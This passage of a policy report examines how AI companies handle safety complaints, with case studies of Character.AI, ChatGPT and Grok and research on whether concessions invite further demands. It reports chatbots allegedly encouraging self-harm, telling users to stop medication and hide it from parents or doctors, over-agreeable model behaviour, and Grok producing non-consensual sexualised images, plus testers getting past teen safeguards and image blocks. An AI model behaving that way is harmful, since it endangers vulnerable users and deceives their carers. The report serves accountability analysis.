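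The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a missing warning may be legal and need not mean that anyone ignored a complaint. A company the size of Google's owner, Alphabet, could investigate a harmful chatbot answer, fix the cause and reasonably conclude that shareholders did not need to know. The study also matched incidents to disclosures leniently, counting a general warning about inaccurate AI as disclosure of a particular inaccurate answer. It left out companies that do not file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

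None of the three studies can show whether a developer investigated a complaint carefully in private or never read it. Developers could settle this by publishing how many safety complaints they receive, how many distinct hazards they confirm and how long each remains unresolved.

### Rewards and legal protection for researchers

Many technology companies run a *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Sidhu and colleagues report that eight of the 11 developers they cover have one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The count is approximate because they describe a way to submit flaws to Magic and NVIDIA but mention no reward, and they mention bounties at xAI, which is not among the eight.

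A bounty gives skilled people a reason to look for flaws and to tell the company first. But many of these schemes focus on security. Microsoft's rewards reports of significant security issues, and xAI's encourages outsiders to report security problems. The pharmacist may find that her report doesn't qualify, because a chatbot confusing pounds with kilograms isn't a security breach, even though the fault could injure a child. Anthropic's bounties cover weaknesses in its models as well as its security, but the schemes are private. The company also has a separate email address for safety problems that users find.

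The way a company pays bounties for reported flaws can distort the reports it receives. If it rewards only the first person to report a flaw, people who find it later have little reason to report it, and the company may not learn that its fix failed. If it pays only researchers who keep quiet, users may go on relying on a faulty product without knowing about the flaw. Ordinary users are also unlikely to know that a bounty exists, so a company that investigates bounty reports quickly and leaves customer complaints waiting will favour experts over the people most likely to get hurt.

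Researchers may need legal protection more than money. Someone who gets into a company's systems to expose a weakness, as Hacktron AI's researchers did at OpenAI, may act much as a criminal would until they report it. Testing a chatbot may also require provoking answers that its terms of use forbid. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow its rules. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Cohere's disclosure policy offers clear protections for "legitimate research practices".

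The value of such a promise depends on who decides which research is legitimate. A researcher needs to know beforehand whether she may test for harmful answers as well as security flaws, how much data she may look at, and when she may publish if the company does nothing. A company also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing a case or another company from suing, so a researcher who finds the same flaw in three chatbots needs protection from all three developers.

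### Signs of a poor investigation

An investigation can look thorough even when its design keeps it from finding new problems. Van Dael and colleagues interviewed 20 people involved in complaints at a large London hospital trust that inspectors had praised for its complaint handling. Investigators there spent much of their time deciding whether each complaint was "well-founded", and they gave more weight to hospital records and staff statements than to patients' accounts. One said that a complaint would not be upheld if the patient's recollection differed from what the investigator had established. The hospital therefore learned mainly about problems that its own records already showed. An AI company makes the same mistake if it rejects the parents' complaints because its logs contain no errors, when those logs record only whether the chatbot answered and not whether the dose was right.

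Another bad sign is that investigators talk to the people who run the product but not to the complainant. At the London trust, staff could discuss a case with the investigator at length, while patients and families rarely took part except in highly sensitive cases such as deaths. Some wards also began writing unusually detailed notes when they expected a complaint, which gave them a further advantage.

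A company that collects every complaint can still miss a pattern if its categories are too broad. The trust's administrators had to file many different problems under "clinical treatment", and one of them called the resulting data "false information". An AI company that files most of its complaints under "inaccurate answer" has not yet grouped them by hazard.

Other signs appear after the investigation. Only 4.4% of the trust's complaints led to a recommendation for local action. That could be reasonable if most complaints needed only an explanation, but it would be worrying if patients kept reporting the same problems. Complaints staff did not always see the recommendations acted on. One administrator was chasing seven unfinished actions, most for the third time. The study covered one trust, so it cannot show how common these failures are, though the praise from inspectors suggests they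 are not confined to the worst hospitals.

Senior managers may see none of this if they receive only complaint totals and figures on whether deadlines were met. At another English hospital, where at least 11 babies and a mother died avoidably, the board's reports included the number of complaints and how many of them staff had answered on time, but very little about what the complaints were about. An AI company's board could instead ask for a random sample of 20 closed complaints and have someone outside the product team try to reproduce each fault in the current version.

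## Changing a product step by step

Once a company has confirmed a hazard, it can change part of the product immediately, switch off the affected feature while it builds a full fix, or remove the feature permanently. The company whose chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms could have the chatbot ask parents which unit they mean. It could instead stop the chatbot from giving doses for children until engineers have fixed and tested it, or decide that a chatbot should never give children's doses.

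### Quick change, pause or withdrawal

A quick change can prevent harm while the company works on a full remedy. If the dose fault harms ten children a week and the full remedy takes 12 weeks, the fault will harm 120 children unless the company acts sooner. If the company takes a week to add a question about units, and the question then prevents 60% of the harm, the total falls to 54, with ten children harmed in the first week and four in each of the next 11.

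A pause that also takes a week to arrange would cut the total to ten, as long as parents don't take their questions to an equally dangerous source. If 40% of the harm moves to another chatbot with the same fault, the pause would prevent no more harm than the quick change. Parents who were getting correct answers would also lose them for 11 weeks.

But people can often ignore or avoid a quick change. If parents click past the question half the times it would have helped, it prevents only 30% of the harm and the total rises to 87. A greater danger is that managers move the engineers to other work when complaints fall. If this delays the full remedy from week 12 to week 29, the fault harms 122 children, slightly more than if the company had skipped the quick change and finished the remedy on time.

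The case for a quick change therefore depends on the company completing the fix later. A pause is better when the harm is severe and irreversible, provided the company can say what test result would justify switching the feature back on. Withdrawal makes sense when the hazard comes from what attracts people to the product, because filtering out the hazard would also remove most of the appeal. A company can also withdraw a product from one group of users and keep it for everyone else, as Character.AI eventually did.

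### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI runs an app where people create and talk to chatbots that play celebrities, historical figures and fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and that the company did not notify her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

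Character.AI announced its first changes the same month. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* lists more control over how minors used the chatbots, more moderation, and better detection of conversations about self-harm. Minors could still hold open-ended conversations with the characters.

In December two Texas families sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had exposed their children, aged 11 and 17, to sexual content, given instructions for self-harm and suggested that killing parents could be acceptable. They asked for the platform to be taken offline. The lawsuit came less than two months after the company's first changes, so much of what the families described had probably happened earlier, and the case is poor evidence of whether those changes worked. It did, however, concern a hazard that Character.AI had left largely in place.

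Days later Character.AI released a separate model for teenagers, designed to steer away from sensitive and suggestive replies. It also added a pop-up that directed some users to a suicide helpline, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Parents still had no clear way to find out whether their children used the app, and the parents in both lawsuits said they had not known.

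Outsiders then found ways around the protections. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that teenage accounts could no longer reach certain characters, but an account that claimed to belong to an adult could. *AI Companions Decoded*, which covers tests of several companion apps by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported that users could easily get past Character.AI's protections for teenagers. In September 2025, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published tests on child accounts that logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health, including a chatbot that told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed medication and hide this from their parents.

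These testers were trying to get harmful replies, so their results don't measure how often an ordinary teenager received them. The results do show that the new model still gave some of the replies Character.AI had built it to prevent. Later complaints about such replies therefore concerned a failed fix. The mother who had brought the second lawsuit, identified only as A.F., testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025).

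On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and then less. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Character.AI had spent a year improving its filters, but a better filter can't fix the problem if long, intimate conversations are themselves harmful to some teenagers.

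The new limit depended on knowing who was under 18. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Fortune that the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect privacy. She also worried about cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots, and pointed out that the design features behind this dependency remained in place for adults, which is another *unfixed hazard*.

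In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits from families in several states, including Garcia's. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. An unredacted version of his complaint, filed on 7 October, described harmful chats from 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The settlements and the November limit could not resolve a lawsuit over past harm.

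Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address the company's safety and privacy problems, as National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* reports. In November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject a sale that included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, they wanted the company at least to remove children's chats and other sensitive data from any deal. The sale was a *new hazard* because it created a new way for conversations that had always been sensitive to reach strangers.

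On 2 December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' accounts and chat histories would still move to the new owner so that people could keep using the app. This gave the attorneys general part of what they had asked for. The exclusion may not protect children who had registered as adults, unless the company's age checks had found them. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

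### ChatGPT and users in distress

Matt and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

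OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The controls don't protect teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's. A Washington Post columnist got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Many parents would not have known that their teenager had an account to link. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), given to senators that month, states that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew.

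Parental controls also did not cover adults. In November 2025 more families sued, four of them over deaths, and described ChatGPT as a defective product. Another lawsuit concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Lawyers argued that ChatGPT had worsened his mental health crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help. These cases belong under *unfixed hazard*, although the harm had mostly occurred before the company made its first change, as in the Texas lawsuit against Character.AI.

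OpenAI next tried to protect teenagers without relying on their parents. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published on 18 December, set out principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. On 20 January 2026, the company began estimating which users were under 18 and applying stricter limits to them. It based these estimates on signs such as how old an account was and when its owner used it. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

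Users also reveal their age in what they write, for example by asking about homework. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) argues that chatbots could use such clues to identify children, but reports no known earlier study of whether they did. So for years, companies had relied on age limits that few outsiders had tested.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that critics considered too agreeable, from its consumer app, but brought it back for paying users within days because many of them complained. It withdrew the model from the app again on 13 February 2026. Withdrawing a product to satisfy one group of complainants may therefore lead to complaints from another group, some of whom may depend on the product in ways that worried the first.

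Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October 2026. One concerned Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age but alerted nobody when he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe.

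The allegations are unproven. If a parent had linked his account and the alert did not work, the Habibs' complaint is about a *failed fix*. It is about an *unfixed hazard* if nobody had linked the account, because the alert could not have reached them. He died seven months after OpenAI introduced alerts for parents and three months after it began estimating users' ages.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o designed a 25-day schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. She died on 12 February, the day before OpenAI withdrew the model. Her family argues that OpenAI firmly banned reproducing copyrighted text but gave its guidance on medical advice less force, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.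 OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it had since discontinued.

Medication advice looks like a *new hazard*, since neither parental controls nor age estimation addressed it. But if GPT-4o was dangerous because it went along with whatever users wanted, the same weakness could explain both this case and some of the suicides. OpenAI would then have been treating one hazard as several. Other recent lawsuits allege that ChatGPT helped people plan to harm others, including a woman whose husband says she asked it about poisoning him. Those cases are harder to trace to the same cause.

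### Grok's images of real people

At the start of January 2026, X first responded to complaints about Grok's sexualised images by warning users that they would face consequences if they prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning did not change the tool. xAI's subscriber limit of 9 January moved the harm more than it reduced it, because people could still get the images for free in other ways. Within days Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation into X over the problem, which was still unfixed.

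On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok undressing images of real people. Ofcom says xAI also blocked people from using the separate Grok service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Reuters then tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This was a *failed fix* because X and xAI had tried to remove the hazard this time.

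While gathering evidence about the images, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that their owners were adults. X then blocked these accounts from seeing material labelled as pornography. By October, Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, had also blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images with the separate Grok service. Its companion chatbots, such as "Ani", could no longer have sexually explicit conversations with British users.

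These demands concerned a new hazard, children's access to pornography, though to a manager at X they might have looked like a regulator asking for more after each concession. The changes have gaps. Users can disguise their location, people in other countries may have no such protection, and X's restriction depends on somebody having labelled the pornography correctly. Ofcom said it would monitor the changes. In October it was still deciding whether X had complied with its duties over illegal images. A month earlier, Ofcom (2026) had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

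### What followed each change

The table covers the main changes up to early December 2026. "None known" means no public test of that change is known, though a company may have arranged one privately.

| Change | What it left | Outside test | Next demand | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024: more moderation and self-harm detection | Open-ended chat for minors | None known | Texas families sue, December 2024 | Unfixed hazard |
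| Character.AI, December 2024: model for teenagers, crisis pop-up | Open-ended chat; children who lie about their age | Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action got harmful replies or got past the protections | Complaints to Congress and regulators, 2025 | Failed fix |
| Character.AI, November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Adults; minors who pass as adults | None known | Lawyer calls for design changes, October 2025; states oppose sale of chats, November 2026 | Unfixed hazard; new hazard |
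| Character.AI, December 2026: minors' accounts left out of the sale | Adults' chats | Sale not yet complete | None by 2 December | – |
| ChatGPT, September 2025: parental controls | Adults; teenagers without linked accounts | Columnist got round them | More families sue, November 2025 | Unfixed hazard |
| ChatGPT, December 2025 and January 2026: rules for teenagers, age estimation | Adults; teenagers whom the system misses | None known | Habib lawsuit, October 2026 | Unfixed hazard or failed fix |
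| ChatGPT, February 2026: GPT-4o withdrawn | Similar weaknesses in other models, if any | Users could see that it had gone | Wan lawsuit, October 2026 | Probably new hazard |
| Grok, 9 January 2026: some requests for subscribers only | Editing button, website and app | CNN found these routes open | Ofcom investigates, January 2026 | Unfixed hazard |
| Grok, 14 January 2026: block on undressing real people | Requests that got past the block | Reuters still obtained images | Reuters reports failures; Ofcom raises pornography | Failed fix; new hazard |
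| Grok, by October 2026: British limits on pornography | Other countries; disguised locations | Ofcom monitoring | Ofcom's decision on X pending | – |

In all three cases, the first demand after the first change concerned something the change had left out. This doesn't prove that the omission caused the demand. The Texas families would probably have sued Character.AI over past harm even if it had banned minors in October 2024, and the same is probably true of the families who sued OpenAI in November 2025. A full remedy could have prevented later injuries, and the lawsuits over them, but could not have undone earlier ones. A company that fixes a hazard should expect complaints to continue for a while, and check when the harm happened before deciding the fix has failed.

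Grok provides clearer evidence because critics responded to the subscriber limit immediately, without waiting months for lawyers to prepare a case, and journalists could test the ways of making images that the limit didn't block. The demand that followed was about images people could still make that day.

No demand in the table is a clear escalation. The closest are the Texas families' request to take Character.AI offline and the Habibs' request to restrict children's access to ChatGPT, both of which went beyond what the companies had conceded. But these requests came from new complainants who said the product had harmed their own children, not from people who had received what they wanted and then asked for more.

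Three prominent cases cannot show how often partial changes lead to further demands, or how often those demands are escalations. Even if one in five series of complaints included an escalation, three series picked at random would include none about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). These three were also not picked at random, because a company that quietly fixes a hazard with one small change is seldom in the news.

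### Whether the companies could have done more sooner

Character.AI could probably have stopped offering open-ended chat to many minors in December 2024. It was already giving teenagers a different model, so it could tell which users had said they were under 18. Switching off a feature for those users is easier than training a model to behave well in every conversation. Finding children who had lied about their age would have taken longer, but the company could have protected the others first. Teenagers who had given their real age kept open-ended chat for almost another year.

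The obvious reason to wait was commercial. SiliconANGLE estimated that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users would leave because of the ban. The company's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told Axios in 2024 that people wanted models of this kind "to be fun to talk to", and that the company was trying to make them both engaging and safe. This was a reasonable aim if better filters could achieve it, but by October 2025 the company was seriously considering that they might not.

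Character.AI had a better reason not to end the chats overnight. If some teenagers had become dependent on a chatbot, losing it suddenly could have distressed them, as Jain warned. The company reduced teenagers' chat time over about four weeks. The risk of distress justifies phasing the chats out over a few weeks, but not spending a year on other changes first.

A full remedy for ChatGPT is much harder to define. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from the app and could have kept it out after August 2025, which might have prevented some harm over the next six months. But withdrawing one model could not have protected every user in distress, because people can confide in any chatbot. Withdrawing ChatGPT altogether would have taken it away from people who used it safely and from some who may have found it helpful in a crisis.

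OpenAI also can't simply alert a relative whenever someone seems to be in danger. If one user in 1,000 is at serious risk in a given week, and a detector flags 95% of those users but also 1% of everyone else, only about 9% of its alerts will concern someone at serious risk. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they have to read private conversations to do it. An unnecessary alert could also expose a teenager to an abusive parent, or lead an adult never to mention suicidal thoughts again.

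OpenAI has cited privacy and freedom as reasons to treat teenagers and adults differently. In September 2025 Altman wrote that these principles conflicted with teenagers' safety, which OpenAI would put first for users under 18. Adults would have more freedom, but some would have to show identification, which he acknowledged would reduce their privacy. The following month he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health and planned to relax the restrictions for adults.

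This is a fair argument for different limits, but adults in crisis can also be in danger. An adult can reasonably want a chatbot to discuss suicide in a novel or answer a frank medical question. OpenAI can allow that and still stop the model from encouraging someone who seems to be in danger, which restricts other adults very little. Privacy is a stronger objection to alerts and identity checks than to changing the chatbot's replies.

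Adult users' freedom matters much less in Grok's case, because the people in the images did not choose to take the risk. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, and X placed the responsibility on users in its warning. But a woman whose picture someone else has altered has not agreed to any terms of use and can't protect herself by closing her account.

xAI also had a simple way to pause. On 9 January it was able to switch off one route to the images for everyone who did not pay, so it could probably have switched off the editing of photographs of people for all users, on every route, while it built a reliable block. This would have annoyed people who wanted to retouch a holiday picture. They could have used other software for a few weeks, and xAI could have restored the feature once outside testers had tried and failed to misuse it.

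## Whether partial concessions invite further demands

A manager may agree with a complaint and still not want to act on it, because she expects that conceding will bring more demands. The cases of Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI are too few to show whether she is right. If she is wrong, her company will refuse demands it should have met.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose staff ask an AI company to let outsiders test every new model before launch, and the company agrees to outside tests of its most powerful model only. The manager thinks this was a mistake, because staff will soon ask for more. Her argument depends on five premises:

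1. Other people see the concession, or the same complainants remember it.
2. They conclude that demands on this company succeed.
3. They have something more to ask for.
4. The concession does not satisfy them enough to offset their new confidence.
5. Refusal would have deterred them.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If staff cared only about the most powerful model, they have nothing more to ask for. If a refusal would have sent them to a journalist, the company would have faced a more damaging demand than the one it avoided by refusing. To judge whether a concession was unwise, the manager therefore has to compare the demand that followed it with what would have followed a refusal.

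### When it pays to look tough

Game theorists have used the *chain-store game*, which Reinhard Selten described in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), to study when toughness is worthwhile. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays away, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 from another business. If the rival opens and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, both earn 0.

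A price war costs the chain 2 in that town, but scaring off a single later rival earns it an extra 3, so fighting the first few rivals looks worthwhile. In the last town, though, there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share the market. The rival in the 19th town knows this, and so knows that a price war there would not scare off the last rival. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so a logical chain never fights and every rival opens. Selten called this a paradox because he found it more convincing that a chain would fight in the early towns.

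In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that if rivals suspect even slightly that the chain may be the sort that always fights, an ordinary chain can gain by acting as if it is. It has to keep this up, because if it shared the market even once, every later rival would know it was ordinary. With Selten's figures, a rival stays away if it thinks the chance of a price war is above 50%.

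The best argument for the manager's view is that her company may have a valuable reputation for refusing demands, and one concession could destroy it.

But a rival shop only causes the chain a loss, so scaring it off preserves the chain's full profit in that town. A complainant may give the company information about a hazard that can cause damage whether or not anybody complains. If the company scares the complainant off, the hazard remains, and the company may never learn how serious it is.

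### How activists choose what to demand

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled campaigns against companies more directly. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward such as public praise, and threatens harm such as a boycott. The company gives way if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

where π(x_D) is its profit if it meets the demand, π(x_0) is its profit if it carries on as before, r is the reward and h is the harm. The activist does not know whether the company is responsive, meaning that it will give way when this condition holds, or recalcitrant, meaning that it will refuse on principle.

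The activist demands more when the company is more likely to be responsive. The table uses Baron and Diermeier's formulas with invented figures. The activist values each unit of change at 2, each unit costs the company 1, and a reward or harm costs the activist the square of its size.

| Chance that the company is responsive | Size of the demand | Threatened harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
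| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |

Activists make bigger threats against responsive companies because they seldom have to carry out those threats, and bigger threats let them demand more. If a concession raises an activist's estimate of the probability that a company is responsive from 50% to 80%, the next demand is two and a half times as large. A responsive company therefore has a reason to look stubborn. Baron and Diermeier suggest that it might fight shareholder resolutions, sue a regulator or challenge activists, and they call this a perverse effect of activism. An AI company that reasoned this way could reject a safety complaint that its own engineers thought was correct.

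In the same model, a partial concession can end a campaign. Suppose the chance that the company is responsive is 50%, so the activist would demand a change of 2. If she can credibly promise to leave the company alone afterward, she would settle for a voluntary change of 0.5, because that is as much as she would expect to gain from a costly and uncertain campaign. Without such a promise, she can accept the 0.5 and then demand another 2. The company expects this and makes no voluntary change.

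Whether a partial concession ends the complaints depends partly on whether the complainants can keep a bargain. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, had reason to keep its bargains because it expected to campaign against many more companies. When it ended its campaign against Citigroup's lending, it agreed not to criticise the bank without warning it first. Baron and Diermeier wrote in 2005 that the group had never had to restart a campaign because a company broke its word. But an agreement with one group doesn't bind others, and Starbucks became a target of more radical groups after making concessions to moderate ones. An AI company faces this problem with thousands of users, and with employees who have no union or council to bargain for them.

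The banks' experience also casts doubt on the idea that refusal deters people. Citigroup resisted for three years and then gave in. The activists went on to Bank of America, which conceded immediately, and JP Morgan Chase, which held out for a year. The Rainforest Action Network asks each new target in an industry to do more than the last one did, so a concession can lead to a larger demand on a rival. Citigroup's chief executive offered to call the other two banks to urge similar changes. An AI company that accepts a costly safety measure has the same reason to want its rivals to accept it.

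Baron and Diermeier supported their model with examples and acknowledged that nobody had yet studied campaigns systematically. They also assumed that every improvement lowers the company's profit, before counting any reward from the activist. That may be true when a bank turns down a profitable loan. It is often false for a safety hazard, because fixing one may spare the company a lawsuit or a failed launch, even if nobody demanded the fix.

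### What refusal leaves in place

An invented example shows how the hazard changes the argument. Suppose people can complain inside the company or go public, and either route succeeds if the company removes the remaining harm. Complaining inside takes effort and risk that count as 15, on the same scale as the harm. Going public counts as 46 and has a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit of each route is its chance of success multiplied by the remaining harm. People choose the route whose expected benefit most exceeds its effort and risk, or stay silent if neither route leaves them better off.

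| Company's answer | Chance of success inside | Remaining harm | Value of complaining inside (cost 15) | Value of going public (cost 46) | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 50 | Complain inside |
| Partial fix | 0.4 | 70 | 28 | 35 | Complain inside again |
| Full remedy | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 5 | Stop |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 50 | Go public |

At first both routes are worth trying, but people complain inside the company because that leaves them 5 better off, compared with 4 for going public. The company then makes a partial fix, which removes 30% of the harm but doubles people's estimate of their chance of success. Their motive to complain therefore rises from 20 to 28, so the manager was right that the concession would encourage them.

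Refusal does stop the internal complaints, contrary to what she claimed, because complaining internally is then worth 10 and costs 15. But all of the harm remains, and going public is now the only route worth its cost. After the partial fix, going public is worth 35 and costs 46, so the complaints stay inside the company, where managers can deal with them more easily.

A full remedy ends the complaints, even though people find the company just as receptive as they did after the partial fix. They have learned that complaining works but have little left to complain about. A large enough partial fix would also end the complaints. If a complaint's chance of success doubles, the motive to complain weakens whenever the company removes more than half of the harm. Internal complaints stop once the remaining harm falls below 37.5 (15 divided by 0.4).

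The next complaint may also be a good thing. If people had learned nothing about their chances from the partial fix, complaining again would be worth only 14 (0.2 × 70), just under its cost, and they would have stopped with 70% of the harm still in place. The concession did cause the next demand, but that demand was to remove a real hazard. The demand is bad for the company only if removing the rest of the harm would cost more than it is worth, and even then it may be good for the public.

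Refusal can silence people if the burden of speaking out is high enough. If the burden of going public were 60 instead of 46, people who met a refusal would not complain at all. The company would conclude that firmness had worked, even though the harm would still be 100.

People act on the harm they believe remains, which may differ from the true amount. If a company has removed most of a harm but its critics think most of it remains, they will keep complaining. The company sees this as escalation, while the critics think the hazard still hasn't been fixed. An independent test could bring their estimates closer. It would help less with a disagreement like the one over Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, because employees who think training should stop altogether may see almost any delay as a small part of what is needed.

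The figures are invented, so we need evidence about real organisations to know how often refusal pushes people to go public or how much a concession encourages them.

### Whether companies become easier to move

*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) provides the closest evidence on whether companies become more open to later demands after activists pressure them. The study followed 300 companies from 1993 to 2009, chosen at random from those that had been in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, at some point in that period.

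To measure receptivity, the researchers looked at how each company answered shareholders' proposals on social issues. A company could agree to a proposal, in which case the shareholders who filed it withdrew it. Otherwise, it could let shareholders vote or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. The researchers scored each company from −1, if it challenged every proposal at the Commission, to 1, if it agreed to them all.

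Companies that faced more boycotts and proposals were more likely to publish a social-responsibility report or set up a board committee on social issues. The researchers then compared 121 cases in which a company had taken either step with 121 similar companies that had not. The change in receptivity was 0.23 points better after one year for the companies with a new report or committee, and 0.21 points better after four years.

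Much of this difference arose because the comparison companies became less receptive, by about 0.15 points, while the others improved by less than 0.1. A new report or committee may therefore have done more to prevent a company from becoming less receptive than to make it more so. The researchers matched companies on characteristics such as size, status and media attention, but a new chief executive who welcomed criticism could still have both set up a committee and accepted more proposals.

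Brayden King, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) that a company may start reporting on an issue to protect itself from activists, but then has to hire people who understand it, sometimes including former activists. These employees want the company to do well on the issue, so they argue for further change from inside.

This supports part of the manager's argument, since people may be right to expect a company with a new committee to be more receptive. But McDonnell and colleagues measured how companies answered demands, not how many more demands the change brought. They suggested that receptive companies may have attracted a surge of proposals and then become stricter in response, but only as a possible explanation for findings in other research.

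Most of the reports and committees were not direct concessions either. Shareholders had asked for better social-responsibility reporting in 194 proposals, but only three companies published their first report in the year after receiving such a proposal. No proposal asked for a committee. The study is therefore more relevant to an AI company that sets up a safety committee under general pressure than to one that grants part of a specific request.

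An AI company that responds to complaints by appointing a committee or evaluators could also face further demands. If the appointees are competent, they will find hazards that nobody had complained about and ask the company to fix them. These hazards existed before the appointments, and the company pays these people to find them, though a manager might see the requests as a drawback of having given way.

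### Which companies face the most demands

McDonnell and colleagues also compared companies by how they had answered earlier proposals. Each observation covers one company in one year.

| | Resistant | Neutral | Receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotts per year | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Social proposals per year | 1.46 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Observations | 304 | 3,654 | 1,130 |

Resistant companies faced more than twice as many proposals and boycotts as receptive ones, the opposite of what we would expect if refusal deterred activists. But resistant companies were also larger and more often in the news, which attracts activists regardless of how a company responds. Frequent proposals may also make companies more resistant, since a company that receives many has more reason to start challenging them.

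It would be risky to conclude that the safest course is to let people have their say and concede nothing just because neutral companies faced the fewest demands. The three groups contain 5,088 of the 5,100 possible observations (300 companies over 17 years), so the neutral group almost certainly includes companies that had never received a social proposal. Those companies would show few demands regardless of how they would have responded to one. Neutral companies were also the smallest and the least often in the news.

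In *Taking Aim*, a later paper, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argued that activists have reasons to target both the most receptive companies and the most resistant ones. Receptive companies are easy to persuade, while resistant ones are easier to portray as villains, which helps activists win supporters. They tested this idea on 300 large companies over 15 years. If they are right, a neutral company may attract more demands by becoming either receptive or resistant. Managers who face new demands after making a concession therefore can't assume that refusing would have prevented them.

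The reasoning about villains applies best to campaign groups, which can choose their targets. An employee who finds a faulty safeguard can complain only about the company that has it. Parents whose child was harmed by a chatbot do not pick the most receptive AI company to complain about. Most of the research on targeting therefore helps little in predicting complaints from staff and injured users, though it helps more in predicting what organisations such as AIWI or ParentsTogether Action might do.

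Activists may also choose a company because of its image. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, studied boycotts and found that companies that cultivated a reputable, socially responsible image were more likely to become targets. They suggest that bad behaviour stands out more at a company that claims to be virtuous, and that a well-regarded target brings activists more attention. Neither reason requires the company to have conceded anything. An AI company that advertises its concern for safety should therefore expect closer scrutiny, and shouldn't assume that its past concessions caused it.

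### Confrontation and quiet pressure

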